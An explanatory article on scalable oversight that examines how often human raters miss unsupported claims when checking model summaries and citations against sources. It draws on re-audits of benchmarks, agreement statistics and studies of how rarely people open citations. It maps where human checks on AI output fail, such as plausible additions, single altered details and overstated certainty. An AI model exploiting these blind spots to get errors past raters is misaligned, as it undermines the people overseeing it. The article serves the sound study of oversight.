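# What human raters miss when checking a model's claims against evidence they can see

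## What is the checking task, and how is accuracy measured?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, summarise documents, answer questions with citations and describe images. They sometimes write things that their source material doesn't support, so developers and researchers ask people to compare the output with the source. These people, called raters, may be crowdworkers, professional annotators or experts. A grounded claim is one that a rater can check against a particular source, such as a document, a cited page or an image.

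Developers use raters' verdicts to count a model's errors, to train models, and to test machine judges, which are language models that rate or check another model's output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. An error that raters accept can then earn as much reward as a correct statement.

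Scalable oversight is the field that looks for ways to supervise AI when unaided people cannot judge its work reliably, or cannot judge enough of it. Typical examples of such work are a very long proof or a large program. Checking a summary against its source document seems easier, because the rater has the evidence and mostly has to read it to see whether a supporting passage exists. If people miss many errors even here, that casts doubt on any plan that relies on them to check harder work.

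### A small example

Suppose the source is this invented notice:

> The bridge at Ellerby closed on 3 March after engineers found cracks in two cables. The council expects repairs to take eight weeks. Until the bridge reopens, a free ferry will carry pedestrians and cyclists, but no cars.

A model summarises it:

> Ellerby's bridge closed in March because of cracked cables. Repairs should take eight weeks. A free ferry will carry pedestrians, cyclists and cars in the meantime.

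The first two sentences are faithful, meaning that the source fully supports them, but the ferry sentence is not. For a rater, accepting the ferry sentence is a miss, and marking the sentence about repairs as wrong is a false alarm.

Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that raters give partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 on average. Most benchmarks (shared test sets with an answer key) record only one human verdict per summary, so the researchers tested this indirectly. They had five language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks, then compared the human verdict on each summary with its lowest sentence score and with its average. On two benchmarks, the average matched the human verdicts better for all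 five models; on the other two, it did so for three of the five. This could also happen because one mistaken sentence score affects the minimum more than the average, but the researchers checked the models against hand-labelled sentences and found their error rates too low to explain the result. A verdict of "faithful" on a whole summary may therefore often mean "mostly faithful", and a miss rate for whole summaries is not comparable with one for single sentences.

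### Faithful and true

A faithful answer is one that the source supports, even if the source is wrong. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the source gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model writes 1998. The model's answer is correct but unfaithful because it contradicts the source. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned this idea into a test that raters can apply. The rater puts "According to the source" in front of the claim and asks whether an ordinary reader would affirm the result. The test deliberately excludes whether the source itself should be believed.

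In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argued that summaries need not be strictly faithful to the source article, as long as background knowledge supports what they add. For example, one of their models correctly added the year 2016 to its summary of a BBC article about a London mayoral election, although the article never mentions the year. Such correct additions were rare at the time. More than 90% of the material that their models added from outside the article was wrong.

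Today's models know more, which has made the grey area between supported and unsupported claims a practical problem for anyone writing instructions to raters. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a document in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus wears a green jacket and a summary in which he wins the Masters Tournament. A rater who follows golf will call the summary supported and another rater may not, though neither is careless. The paper gives a separate label to claims that follow from the document only with the help of outside knowledge, and about 9% of the sentences in its model-written summaries received that label. If the instructions don't say how much outside knowledge is allowed, some of the "misses" in a study will be disagreements about the rule.

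### What the rater could see

Studies of checking differ in how much evidence they give the rater, and they often report their results in the same words regardless.

In some studies, raters can see the whole source. Maynez and colleagues showed each rater an article and a one-sentence summary of it. Ding and colleagues also gave raters software that highlighted the passages most likely to be relevant to a sentence, and web search for checking facts outside the source.

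In some checking tasks, the rater sees only an extract from the source. Rashkin and colleagues' definition allows this, because the "source" may be a few parts of a much larger body of text. In their example, a single Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his debut album came out, which together support the claim that he was 25 at the time. A rater with that paragraph can work out his age but cannot know whether the rest of the article corrects one of the dates.

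Sometimes the rater must find the evidence. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had people check chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical professionals could rely on what they knew, while students and AI researchers were told to find at least one source.

The reason a rater wrongly accepts a claim can differ by setting. If the rater had the full document on screen, they overlooked or misread something. If they had only an extract, the passage that refutes the claim may lie outside it. If they had to search for evidence, they may never have reached the right page, which is more a failure of retrieval than of reading. Only the full-document setting directly tests the "easy case" of oversight.

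### A hundred claims

Take 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong. The share of checked claims that really are wrong is the prevalence, here 10%. The miss rate is the share of the real errors that a rater accepts. Four invented raters check the same 100 claims:

| Rater | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
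| Lenient | 4 | 6 | 2 | 92% | 60% |
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 16 | 82% | 20% |
| Confused | 4 | 6 | 16 | 78% | 60% |

The rater who accepts everything is right about 90 claims, scores 90%, and has missed every error. The strict rater finds eight of the ten errors and still comes out with a lower score, because 16 false alarms cost more than eight catches earn. Accuracy also moves with prevalence. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, balanced their test collection so that roughly half the claims were unsupported, and on a set like that accepting everything earns about 50%. (Whether people also behave differently when errors are rare is a question for psychology, and a separate one.)

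The lenient rater and the confused one both miss six errors out of ten, but for different reasons, and signal detection theory offers a way to tell them apart. The theory assumes that each claim seems suspicious to the rater to some degree, and that the rater objects when suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong claims seem more suspicious than correct ones on average, though the two groups overlap. Discrimination is the distance between the groups. The confused rater has poor discrimination, and so has trouble telling wrong claims from correct ones, while the lenient rater has a high threshold, and may notice that something is off but not object.

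The standard measure of discrimination is d′. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* gives the formula as d′ = z(H) − z(F). Here H is the share of errors that the rater catches, F is the share of correct claims that the rater wrongly flags (false alarms), and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The lenient and strict raters in the table both have a d′ of about 1.8, so they are equally good at telling errors from correct claims and differ only in how readily they object. The confused rater's d′ is about 0.7. Telling the lenient rater to be tougher should therefore help, but the confused rater would only swap some misses for more false alarms.

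A study that counts only the errors caught cannot distinguish worse discrimination from a higher threshold. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this point about research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. Catches fall in both cases, but false alarms rise when discrimination worsens and fall when the threshold rises. They add that if false alarms start near zero, they have little room to fall, and the two explanations become hard to separate.

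Real annotators do apply different thresholds. The two annotators for *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of passages in news articles that may bias a reader, checked the same 50 articles for negativity bias. One marked it in 24 articles and the other in 11.

### Who decides which claims are wrong?

Everything in the table depends on knowing which ten claims are bad. Researchers score raters or machines against a gold label, which is the answer they treat as correct. They have three main ways of getting it.

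**Planted errors.** A researcher takes a correct claim and adds an error, for example by changing it to say that the ferry takes cars, which makes scoring simple. Researchers can also use this method to make known-answer items, which are claims of known status hidden among the others to measure a rater's accuracy. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes mixing such summaries into crowdworkers' tasks and replacing all the answers of anyone who scored too low on them.

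The weakness of planting errors is that they may be easier to spot than the ones models make unprompted. Some evidence for this comes from tests of language models, not human raters. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) examined errors that language models had failed to flag. Many were details that were true but absent from the source. When annotators replaced these with false details of the same kind (another British city in place of London, for instance), the detection rate was 88.1%. A researcher who planted only false details would not have discovered that models miss true but unsupported ones. The text around a planted error can also contain natural errors that nobody has labelled, and a rater who flags one is wrongly scored as raising a false alarm.

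**Adjudication** is a second review that settles disputed or suspected errors. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections of chatbot answers to adjudicators, nearly all because the first annotators disagreed with each other or because GPT-5, acting as a machine judge, disagreed with them. An error that every annotator and GPT-5 missed would normally not reach an adjudicator, so it stays in the data as a correct claim.

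The adjudicators could be wrong too. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, and pairs of professional fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. The adjudicators also read the earlier reviewers' comments before deciding. This helps when a comment is right, but it can also anchor adjudicators to an earlier answer, and a wrong comment could persuade them.

In a **re-audit**, researchers check the labels in an existing dataset. Seo and colleagues ran four language models over 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, used machine judges to help narrow the disputed labels down to 344, and re-read those by hand. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all claims) and another 159 claims too ambiguous to label. The errors included both unsupported claims labeled as supported and supported claims labeled as unsupported. Among the claims from one set of news summaries, the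 number labeled "supported" rose from 47 to 62 after correction, so at least 15 had been wrongly labeled as unsupported.

This kind of re-audit rechecks only the cases where a model's output differs from the human label. It can't find errors that the original rater and all the models missed, so 6.7% is best treated as a minimum. A flagged sentence also isn't necessarily an error, even when several models flag it. Zhang and colleagues re-read 78 sentences that all five of their models had flagged in summaries human raters had labeled "faithful". They confirmed 61 as unfaithful, and the other 17 were either faithful or unclear.

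### Agreement

Many datasets offer a different reassurance, that two or more raters labelled the same items and mostly agreed. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that agreement establishes only consistency. Two raters who skim the Ellerby notice in the same way will both accept the claim about the cars, and if they both accept all 100 claims, they will agree perfectly while missing all ten errors.

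Raw agreement also looks better than it should when errors are rare, because people who hardly ever object will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, is

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

where P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two lenient raters flag six claims each out of 100 and have only one of these in common. They agree on 90 claims: the one that both flag and the 89 that both accept. Chance alone would give 0.06² + 0.94², or about 88.7%. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), roughly 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

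Real data can be even more lopsided. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Nearly all the trials randomised individuals. Observed agreement was 84.2%, but kappa was 0.042. Zec and colleagues regard this as a defect of kappa and recommend another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.881 on the same data.

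That advice seems doubtful for error-checking, because the rare label is the one that matters and a low kappa is a fair sign that raters disagree about which claims are wrong. In Cecil and Freedman's medical data, pairs of first annotators agreed 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for varying numbers of raters, was about 0.15. Almost all of this agreement came from two people accepting the same section. When at least one annotator in a pair saw an error, both saw one only about 13% of the time.

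The same data show how misleading a consensus can be. When Cecil and Freedman used the first annotators' unanimous verdicts as gold labels, only 2% of GPT-5's objections counted as correct. After medical experts adjudicated, the figure was 90%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the sections for expert review were chosen partly on the basis of GPT-5's own objections, and fresh runs of the model scored lower. Still, the experts judged that many of the sections the annotators had unanimously passed contained errors.

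## How many errors do people miss in summaries?

Yixin Liu and colleagues published the DeFacto dataset in 2023 to study how human feedback can help correct summaries. Its annotators compared summaries with their source documents, and when they found something unsupported, they explained the problem and wrote a corrected version. Peisakhovsky and colleagues later rechecked 1,650 of these summaries for errors the annotators had not mentioned. They found at least one error in 128 of the 500 summaries that the annotators had judged faithful. Across the whole sample, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

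The miss rate depends on whether you count summaries or individual errors. Of the 500 summaries that the annotators passed, 128 (26%) were bad. That share isn't a miss rate, because it leaves out the bad summaries they caught. They rejected the other 1,150 summaries in the sample. If those rejections were right, they missed 128 of 1,278 bad summaries, or 10%. They missed 504 of 2,131 individual errors, or 24%.

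The rate for individual errors is higher because about 45% of the summaries had more than one. An annotator who noticed one error and overlooked another still rejected the summary, and as many as 376 of the 504 extra errors were in rejected summaries. Some of these may not be real misses, because DeFacto's annotators were explaining why a summary was wrong and had no particular reason to list every error. One of them complained of information that was not in the source, "e.g. BDO title, etc.", and we can't tell what the "etc." covered. The 128 summaries that annotators passed are clearer evidence of misses, because the annotators reported no errors in them.

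### Could the re-audit be wrong?

Peisakhovsky and colleagues first split each explanation into separate errors, correcting it where necessary. In one case, 89 of the 157 schools closed over ten years were rural, according to the source, but the summary gave the rural share of closures over "the past decade" as "almost half". The annotator rightly objected to "almost half" but also objected to "the past decade", which the source supported. The researchers also dropped 64 summaries that were almost entirely invented.

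They then gave each document and summary to GPT-4o and asked it to list as many errors as it could. One of the researchers checked the suggestions against the document and kept the real errors. The researchers dropped 181 summaries because they couldn't tell whether a suggestion was right. For example, GPT-4o flagged a summary for calling an accident "serious" when the document said only that the injured needed hospital treatment.

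Parts of this procedure could inflate the count. The prompt told GPT-4o that every summary was unfaithful, including the 500 that annotators had passed. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a similar hint was true, because the summaries did contain errors. It raised the share of errors that GPT-4o found from 51% to 55%, but lowered the share of its objections that were correct from 77% to 70%. The human check is meant to remove false objections, but reading an objection before deciding may anchor a reviewer to it. Two reviewers who separately judged the objections for 150 summaries agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. Both had read the same objections, though, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the objections swayed them.

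The researchers also applied a strict rule that a summary contains an error if it adds a first name, even the correct one, when the document gives only a surname. A rater who allows background knowledge would pass that summary on purpose. This may account for some of the 128, but at least one of DeFacto's own annotators also objected to added first names, so the original rule may not have been much looser.

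Other parts of the procedure lowered the count. A new error could enter the data only if GPT-4o suggested it, and of 150 errors it missed in later tests, 102 were true details that were absent from the document. The published totals also imply that the researchers dropped 88 of the 500 passed summaries as unclear. Without those, 128 of 412 summaries were bad, or 31%. If all 88 were bad, the share would be 43% of the 500.

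The researchers guessed that more human annotation would find few new errors and used a model instead, so we don't know what a second careful person would have found unaided. Still, "about a quarter" seems a fair estimate of how often DeFacto's annotators were wrong when they passed a summary. That rate may not apply to other data, because the printed examples are one-sentence news summaries and most summaries in the sample contained errors, which is unlikely to be true of a current model's output.

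### Wrong labels in fact-verification data

Each example in a fact-verification benchmark pairs a document with a single claim and a label for whether the document supports it. Seo and colleagues re-audited such benchmarks and found that 6.7% of the labels were wrong and another 9.1% of the claims were too ambiguous to label.

Most of the wrong labels were false alarms, meaning supported claims that had been labelled "unsupported". After correction, the number of supported claims rose by more than 20, even though some claims originally labelled "supported" were removed as ambiguous. Given these totals, at least 70 of the 117 corrections must have changed "unsupported" to "supported". That leaves at most 47 misses among the roughly 875 claims that the benchmarks had labelled "supported", or about 5%, compared with 26% in DeFacto.

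One re-audit searched for errors much harder than the other, which probably explains much of the gap. GPT-4o was prompted to find every possible fault in DeFacto. Seo and colleagues re-read a disputed claim only if three machine judges had all approved the objecting model's reasoning. They had already used a language model to remove claims that were hard to verify, about 42% of the examples. They warn against applying their combined figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the original benchmarks. People also wrote some of the claims, so the figure doesn't only reflect how well raters check models.

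The ambiguous claims show that much of the difficulty lies in the task itself. Two of the researchers read the disputed examples, spending about four minutes on each, and agreed only 52% of the time on the first pass. Of the ambiguous claims, 38% had documents with incomplete or indirect information, such as part of a person's name. Another 30% had vague or ambiguous wording, 20% depended on outside knowledge, and about 10% involved numerical precision, as when the document has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000.

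These label errors can change which machine checker looks best. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact verification, ranked second of nine models on the original labels, but fifth after the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous claims.

### When two people mark the same text

Some studies ask raters to mark the exact words that are wrong, so researchers can see whether two raters who both reject a text object to the same thing.

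Two people checking the same summary often mark different errors. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short promotional "highlights" that a language model had written from hotel descriptions for the travel site trivago. They recruited 124 crowdworkers, who could read and search the description, and had two people mark errors in each of 496 highlights. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the overlap between the two sets of marks was about 0.34 for longer descriptions and 0.28 for shorter ones. The scores fell to about 0.20 and 0.11 when a match also required the same error type.

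Experts at the company checked 60 of these marks and found that 32 were false alarms. The problem was worse with longer descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers marked information as unsupported when they couldn't find it quickly. Careless work is also part of the explanation, since only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks. One check included praise for a Dubai hotel's views over the Hudson River.

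More careful recruitment doesn't solve the problem. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave 230 people a qualification task and hired the best 50. The annotators checked weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports against the structured data that models had used to write them. Overlap between annotators' marks averaged 0.21, or 0.13 when the error type also had to match. The researchers reviewed 108 of these marks and judged only 45% fully correct.

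These overlap scores don't determine a miss rate, because raters who miss different shares of the errors can produce the same score. Suppose that a second rater also marks 30% of what the first rater marks. If neither raises false alarms and they find errors independently, each catches 30% of the errors and misses 70%. If instead half of all marks are false alarms, and these never coincide, each rater must catch 60% of the errors and miss 40% to produce the same overlap. The expert check suggests the hotel data is closer to the case with many false alarms. In practice, some errors are easy and both raters tend to catch them, which raises the overlap and hides misses on the harder ones.

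The hotel workers objected too often, while DeFacto's annotators missed many errors. Both could happen because a rater who can't find the supporting passage has to guess whether it exists. A lenient rater will guess that it does, and a strict rater will guess that it doesn't.

### Do raters average?

A rater who sees a bad sentence may also let the summary pass because the rest is fine. Zhang and colleagues suspected the partial credit and call it averaging bias.

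Label each sentence 1 if it is faithful and 0 if it isn't. The strict rule then gives a summary the minimum of its sentence labels, and partial credit gives it the mean. A rater who must answer yes or no can't answer 0.67, so in practice averaging means accepting a summary when enough of it is right. Here are a strict rater and one who accepts a summary if at least half of its sentences are faithful:

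| Sentence labels | Minimum | Mean | Strict rater | Averaging rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | accepts | accepts |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.67 | rejects | accepts |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.33 | rejects | rejects |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | rejects | rejects |

The test compares how well a rater's verdicts correlate with the minimum and with the mean, and it works even on this tiny set. The strict rater's verdicts correlate at 1.00 with the minimum and 0.77 with the mean, while the averaging rater's correlate at 0.58 with the minimum and 0.89 with the mean. Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that a strict rater's verdicts always correlate better with the minimum if the sentence labels are perfect and sentences are independent and equally likely to be faithful. So under those conditions, if verdicts correlate at least as well with the mean, the raters were not strict.

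In the real test, the sentence labels came from the five machine judges, whose mistakes hurt the minimum more than the mean. Take a summary of three faithful sentences and a judge that gets 13% of sentences wrong. The judge will label all three as faithful 66% of the time (0.87³), so in about a third of cases the minimum drops from 1 to 0. In those cases the mean usually drops only to 0.67. With a bad enough judge, the mean could do better than the minimum even if the raters were perfectly strict.

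For this reason the proof holds only below a certain error rate, which the researchers calculated for each benchmark. The limit is 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN, a collection of news summaries, and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, which is mostly answers and other text that isn't summaries. It is 50% for DiverSumm, which has longer summaries of reports, papers and meetings, and for HaluEval, which uses news summaries. To estimate the judges' real error rates, one person labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark.

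| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean did better | Largest gap in the mean's favour | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.02 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.11 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.14 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.12 | 24 of 27 |

The last column breaks down by benchmark the manual review of 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries labelled "faithful".

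### How strong is the evidence for averaging?

No rater judged the summaries in HaluEval, although it has the clearest numbers, with 20,000 summaries and tiny margins of error. As Zhang and colleagues explain in an appendix, HaluEval took 10,000 published reference summaries from the news sites CNN and Daily Mail, counted them all as faithful, and had ChatGPT write an unfaithful version of each. The labels record how the summaries were made, so they can't show how many errors human raters miss. The 24 confirmed sentences are flaws in the reference summaries, some of which contain leftover web text such as teasers for other articles.

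AggreFact-Other is the only other benchmark on which the mean did better for every judge, but few of its summaries can distinguish the mean from the minimum, because that requires a summary with both good and bad sentences. The person who labelled the sample by hand found such a mixture in about 4% of the summaries, whereas the models reported a mixture in 47%. Part of the problem was that the software that split texts into sentences produced so many fragments that the person could label only 28 of 61 "sentences".

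Zhang and colleagues also tried a deliberately silly rule, which accepts a summary if any one of its sentences is faithful. For two of the five judges, this rule matched the human labels on AggreFact-Other better than the mean did. Human raters are unlikely to follow such a rule. More likely, the judges were flagging too much, so any lenient way of combining their verdicts helped.

The judges' instructions make that plausible. The prompt told them to call a sentence unfaithful when in doubt, while the proof assumes that they err equally often in both directions. The estimated error rates are also less certain than the paper's main text suggests. On AggreFact-CNN they are between 12% and 16%, below the limit of 17.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for each of the five judges extends above that limit, in one case to 26%.

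The results for the other two datasets, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, are mixed, and most of the gaps are well inside the margins of error. Zhang and colleagues reply that the gap can be small even when raters average often. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 when 60% of the labels came from raters who averaged. The simulation is a good reason not to treat small gaps as proof that the raters were strict, but it isn't evidence that they averaged.

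Another problem would remain even with better data. The proof treats the rater's verdict as a fixed function of how many sentences are faithful, so it doesn't cover a rater who knows the strict rule and tries to follow it but overlooks some errors. Suppose a rater overlooks each bad sentence half the time. They will accept a 1, 1, 0 summary half the time and a 1, 0, 0 summary a quarter of the time. On the set of four summaries above, the expected correlation of these verdicts would be 0.61 with the minimum and 0.64 with the mean. The test would therefore classify the rater as averaging, even though they rejected every summary in which they noticed an error.

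Overlooked errors seem the likelier explanation for some of the labels. In CLIFF, which supplies 300 of the 1,017 summaries in AggreFact-CNN, annotators marked the words that were wrong, and the benchmark counts a summary with any marked error as unfaithful. So if a bad summary is labeled "faithful", the annotators didn't mark its errors, and their overall impression of it didn't directly affect the label.

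To miss fewer errors, raters who notice errors but forgive them need a clearer rule, while raters who overlook errors already have the rule and need more time or a better way of searching.

The manual review is more useful than the correlations because it found actual errors in texts that people had passed. Excluding HaluEval, the reviewer confirmed errors in 37 of 51 flagged sentences (73%). The sample is small, and the reviewer could tell that the models had flagged these sentences, because only sentences flagged by all five needed a label. At least three of the five sentences confirmed in DiverSumm were harmless boilerplate, such as a note that a report would be updated as events warranted. These are strictly unfaithful, but few people would call passing them a failure of oversight.

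### Which errors get through?

Many of the confirmed errors change one detail in a sentence that is otherwise right. One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, when the article said their manager was six games from winning the title. Another said Leicester City had won back-to-back matches against Arsenal and West Brom, but the article supported only the win over West Brom. Both summaries come from SummEval, whose annotators scored consistency from 1 to 5. The benchmark counts a SummEval summary as faithful only if every annotator gave it a 5, so several people had given each of these summaries full marks.

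Zhang and colleagues found similar errors in summaries of meetings and interviews. One sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another said that sales-tax collection had risen by 40%, but according to the source it had risen to 40%, from 32% at the same point a year earlier. A rater who looks for "40%" in the source will find it and may stop reading.

Some errors make the source sound more certain or more dramatic than it was. A recommendation to approve terms for a 10.4-acre housing site became a promise that the city would provide the land. A resolution that passed on "the ayes have it" was described as having unanimous support. To catch these errors, a rater has to notice that the summary goes further than the source.

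People also miss wrong attributions. One answer credited research on Andalusian Spanish to a scholar who did not appear in the source. Another text credited an outside company with cloud services, although the source was about a county's own system and never mentioned the company.

Plausible additions may be the hardest errors to catch, because no passage contradicts them and the rater has to search the whole document to confirm that the detail isn't there. Examples include a darts player's nationality in DeFacto and a description of a disease as "rare" in a medical summary. A rater who already knows that the detail is true may not check whether the document mentions it.

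These results don't show which kind of error people miss most. Peisakhovsky and colleagues counted the types of error that language models missed, but not the types that DeFacto's annotators missed. Zhang and colleagues reviewed only errors that five models had all caught, so their review excludes errors that both people and models miss.

### Does it help to check one sentence at a time?

A rater who must judge every sentence can't let a good opening make up for a bad ending, or stop at the first error. These are sensible reasons to expect fewer misses, but neither re-audit tested whether judging each sentence reduces them. A proper test would give two groups of raters the same summaries, with known errors, and ask one group to judge each summary as a whole and the other to judge each sentence.

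Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked language models either to judge whether a summary was faithful or to list every error in it, and counted the summary as unfaithful if the model listed any errors. Models that gave a single verdict missed more of the unfaithful summaries but also raised fewer false alarms. People may or may not behave the same way.

Raters also miss errors when they label single sentences. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on 4,903 sentences from TofuEval, which experts had labelled one by one, and 5,367 from another dataset, MSumBench. A model split each sentence into about five smaller claims, and the five judges checked each claim. The mean of these verdicts matched the human label better than the minimum did in all ten comparisons, although the objections to the original test apply here too.

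All five judges objected to at least one small claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that the experts had passed. The researchers checked ten of these sentences by hand and found real errors in four. In MSumBench, the judges objected to 9.8% of the passed sentences, and five of the ten checked had real errors. Multiplying the rates suggests that around 5% of passed sentences in each dataset contained a real error, though with only ten checks per dataset the true figure could be quite different. At a 5% rate, if errors are independent, a three-sentence summary in which every sentence has passed would have a 14% chance of containing at least one error, and an eight-sentence summary would have a 34% chance.

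Splitting a summary can also create mistakes if the rater no longer sees the rest of it. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that introduces two phones and later says, "Its body is made of titanium." This is true of only one phone, and the reader needs the earlier sentences to know which one "its" refers to. When the researchers removed the preceding sentences from both the training and the testing of their machine checker, its score on meeting summaries fell from 92.2 to 88.6 out of 100. A person would face the same ambiguity, so a sensible format would keep the whole summary on screen and ask about one sentence at a time.

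## What do people miss when a claim has a citation?

A citation points to where the evidence for a claim should be, usually on another page. Readers can miss an unsupported claim because they don't open the source, don't find the relevant passage, or misjudge whether it supports what the model wrote.

Making it easier to find and judge the evidence in a source can't help much if people rarely open the source. Suppose a reader opens the source for a share *o* of the wrong claims, finds the right part in a share *f* of those cases, and then judges the claim correctly in a share *j* of those. Checking then catches *o* × *f* × *j* of the errors. If the last two steps each go right 80% of the time, a reader who opens one source in ten catches 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.4%, of the errors, while one who opens every source catches 64%. These numbers are invented, and readers can also notice some errors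 without opening a source, because they know the subject or the citation is visibly broken.

### Do people open the source?

A model's answer can have many citations to check. English answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity each had a median of 10 to 12 citations in *Sources of Truth* (2026). Reports from Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI, had a median of 74 to 78 in-text citations in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). Seo and colleagues spent about four minutes on each disputed claim in their re-audit, and at that pace, checking every citation in one Asta report would take about five hours.

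Raters can also learn little about an answer from whether it has a citation, because nearly all answers have one. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots told to cite their sources gave at least one web address in 85% to 98% of their answers.

Four recent studies recorded how often people look at the sources:

- Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They looked at what people did after seeing an AI Overview, the generated summary at the top of many Google results.
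- Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, paid 303 people to ask a chatbot any ten questions and rate the answers.
- Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems.
- Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, had 26 creative professionals develop climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from 162 documents.

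| Study | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking one of the first three sources cited | About 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation, which showed the web address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference | About 12% on ChatGPT, the most-checked system |
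| Xu and colleagues | Opening any source document during a 20-minute task | 11 of 26 people |

The last row looks much better than the others, mainly because it counts people. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the participants who saw citations looked at one at least once, the same share as 11 out of 26, but they didn't look often.

The 1% figure comes from ordinary searching, where most people probably didn't intend to check anything. It also leaves out clicks on sources after the first three. The students' task was the closest to a rater's, since they were supposed to judge accuracy. But there were only 12 students, nobody told them to use the references, and they may have felt able to judge some questions unaided, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. A paid rater instructed to open every source should do far better, so none of these figures is a miss rate for professional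 annotation.

People may check more as they get used to a tool. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed logs from Asta, where clicking a citation opens a card with supporting excerpts from the paper. The rate of these clicks rose by 27% between a user's first query and their fourth. This is a relative increase, so the absolute change could be small, such as a rise from 10% to 12.7%.

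### Do citations raise trust when nobody opens them?

Ding and colleagues showed each participant answers with no citations, one citation or five. The citations were either relevant or random, and the random ones came from other participants' questions. The relevant ones were the top Google results for the chatbot's answer, so they were on topic but did not necessarily support it.

Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression that controlled for demographics, citations added 0.394 points, but random citations added 0.268 less, or about 0.13. The evidence that random citations raise trust is weak, though the researchers conclude that they do. With roughly 870 ratings in the random group and 1,064 in the group without citations, the standard error of that 0.13-point gain would be around 0.1. The published code also treats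 each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The penalty for random citations is puzzling too. Participants could tell that a citation was random only by hovering over it, and they hovered over citations for 193 answers. Even if all 193 had random citations, participants would have left more than three-quarters of the answers in the random group unchecked. Participants who had checked a random citation also didn't trust the next few answers less. So much of the penalty may be a chance difference between the groups.

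A larger experiment gives better evidence. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine preset questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some participants saw the answers with clickable references, some of which were invented or broken. On average, references raised trust, and the invented or broken ones raised it as much as the valid ones. When the questions were considered individually, the effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine.

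The experiment shows that a bad reference did not reduce readers' trust in the answer. Trusting an answer with a broken link isn't necessarily a miss, since the answer may still be right.

### What does a preference vote show?

Developers often rank or train models using people's preferences between two answers instead of trust ratings. On Search Arena, a public website, visitors ask two anonymous models that can search the web the same question, then vote for the answer they prefer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) published 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries, collected over seven weeks in spring 2025.

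The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI system a strength score and predicts who wins each comparison:

log(p / (1 − p)) = s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub> + βx

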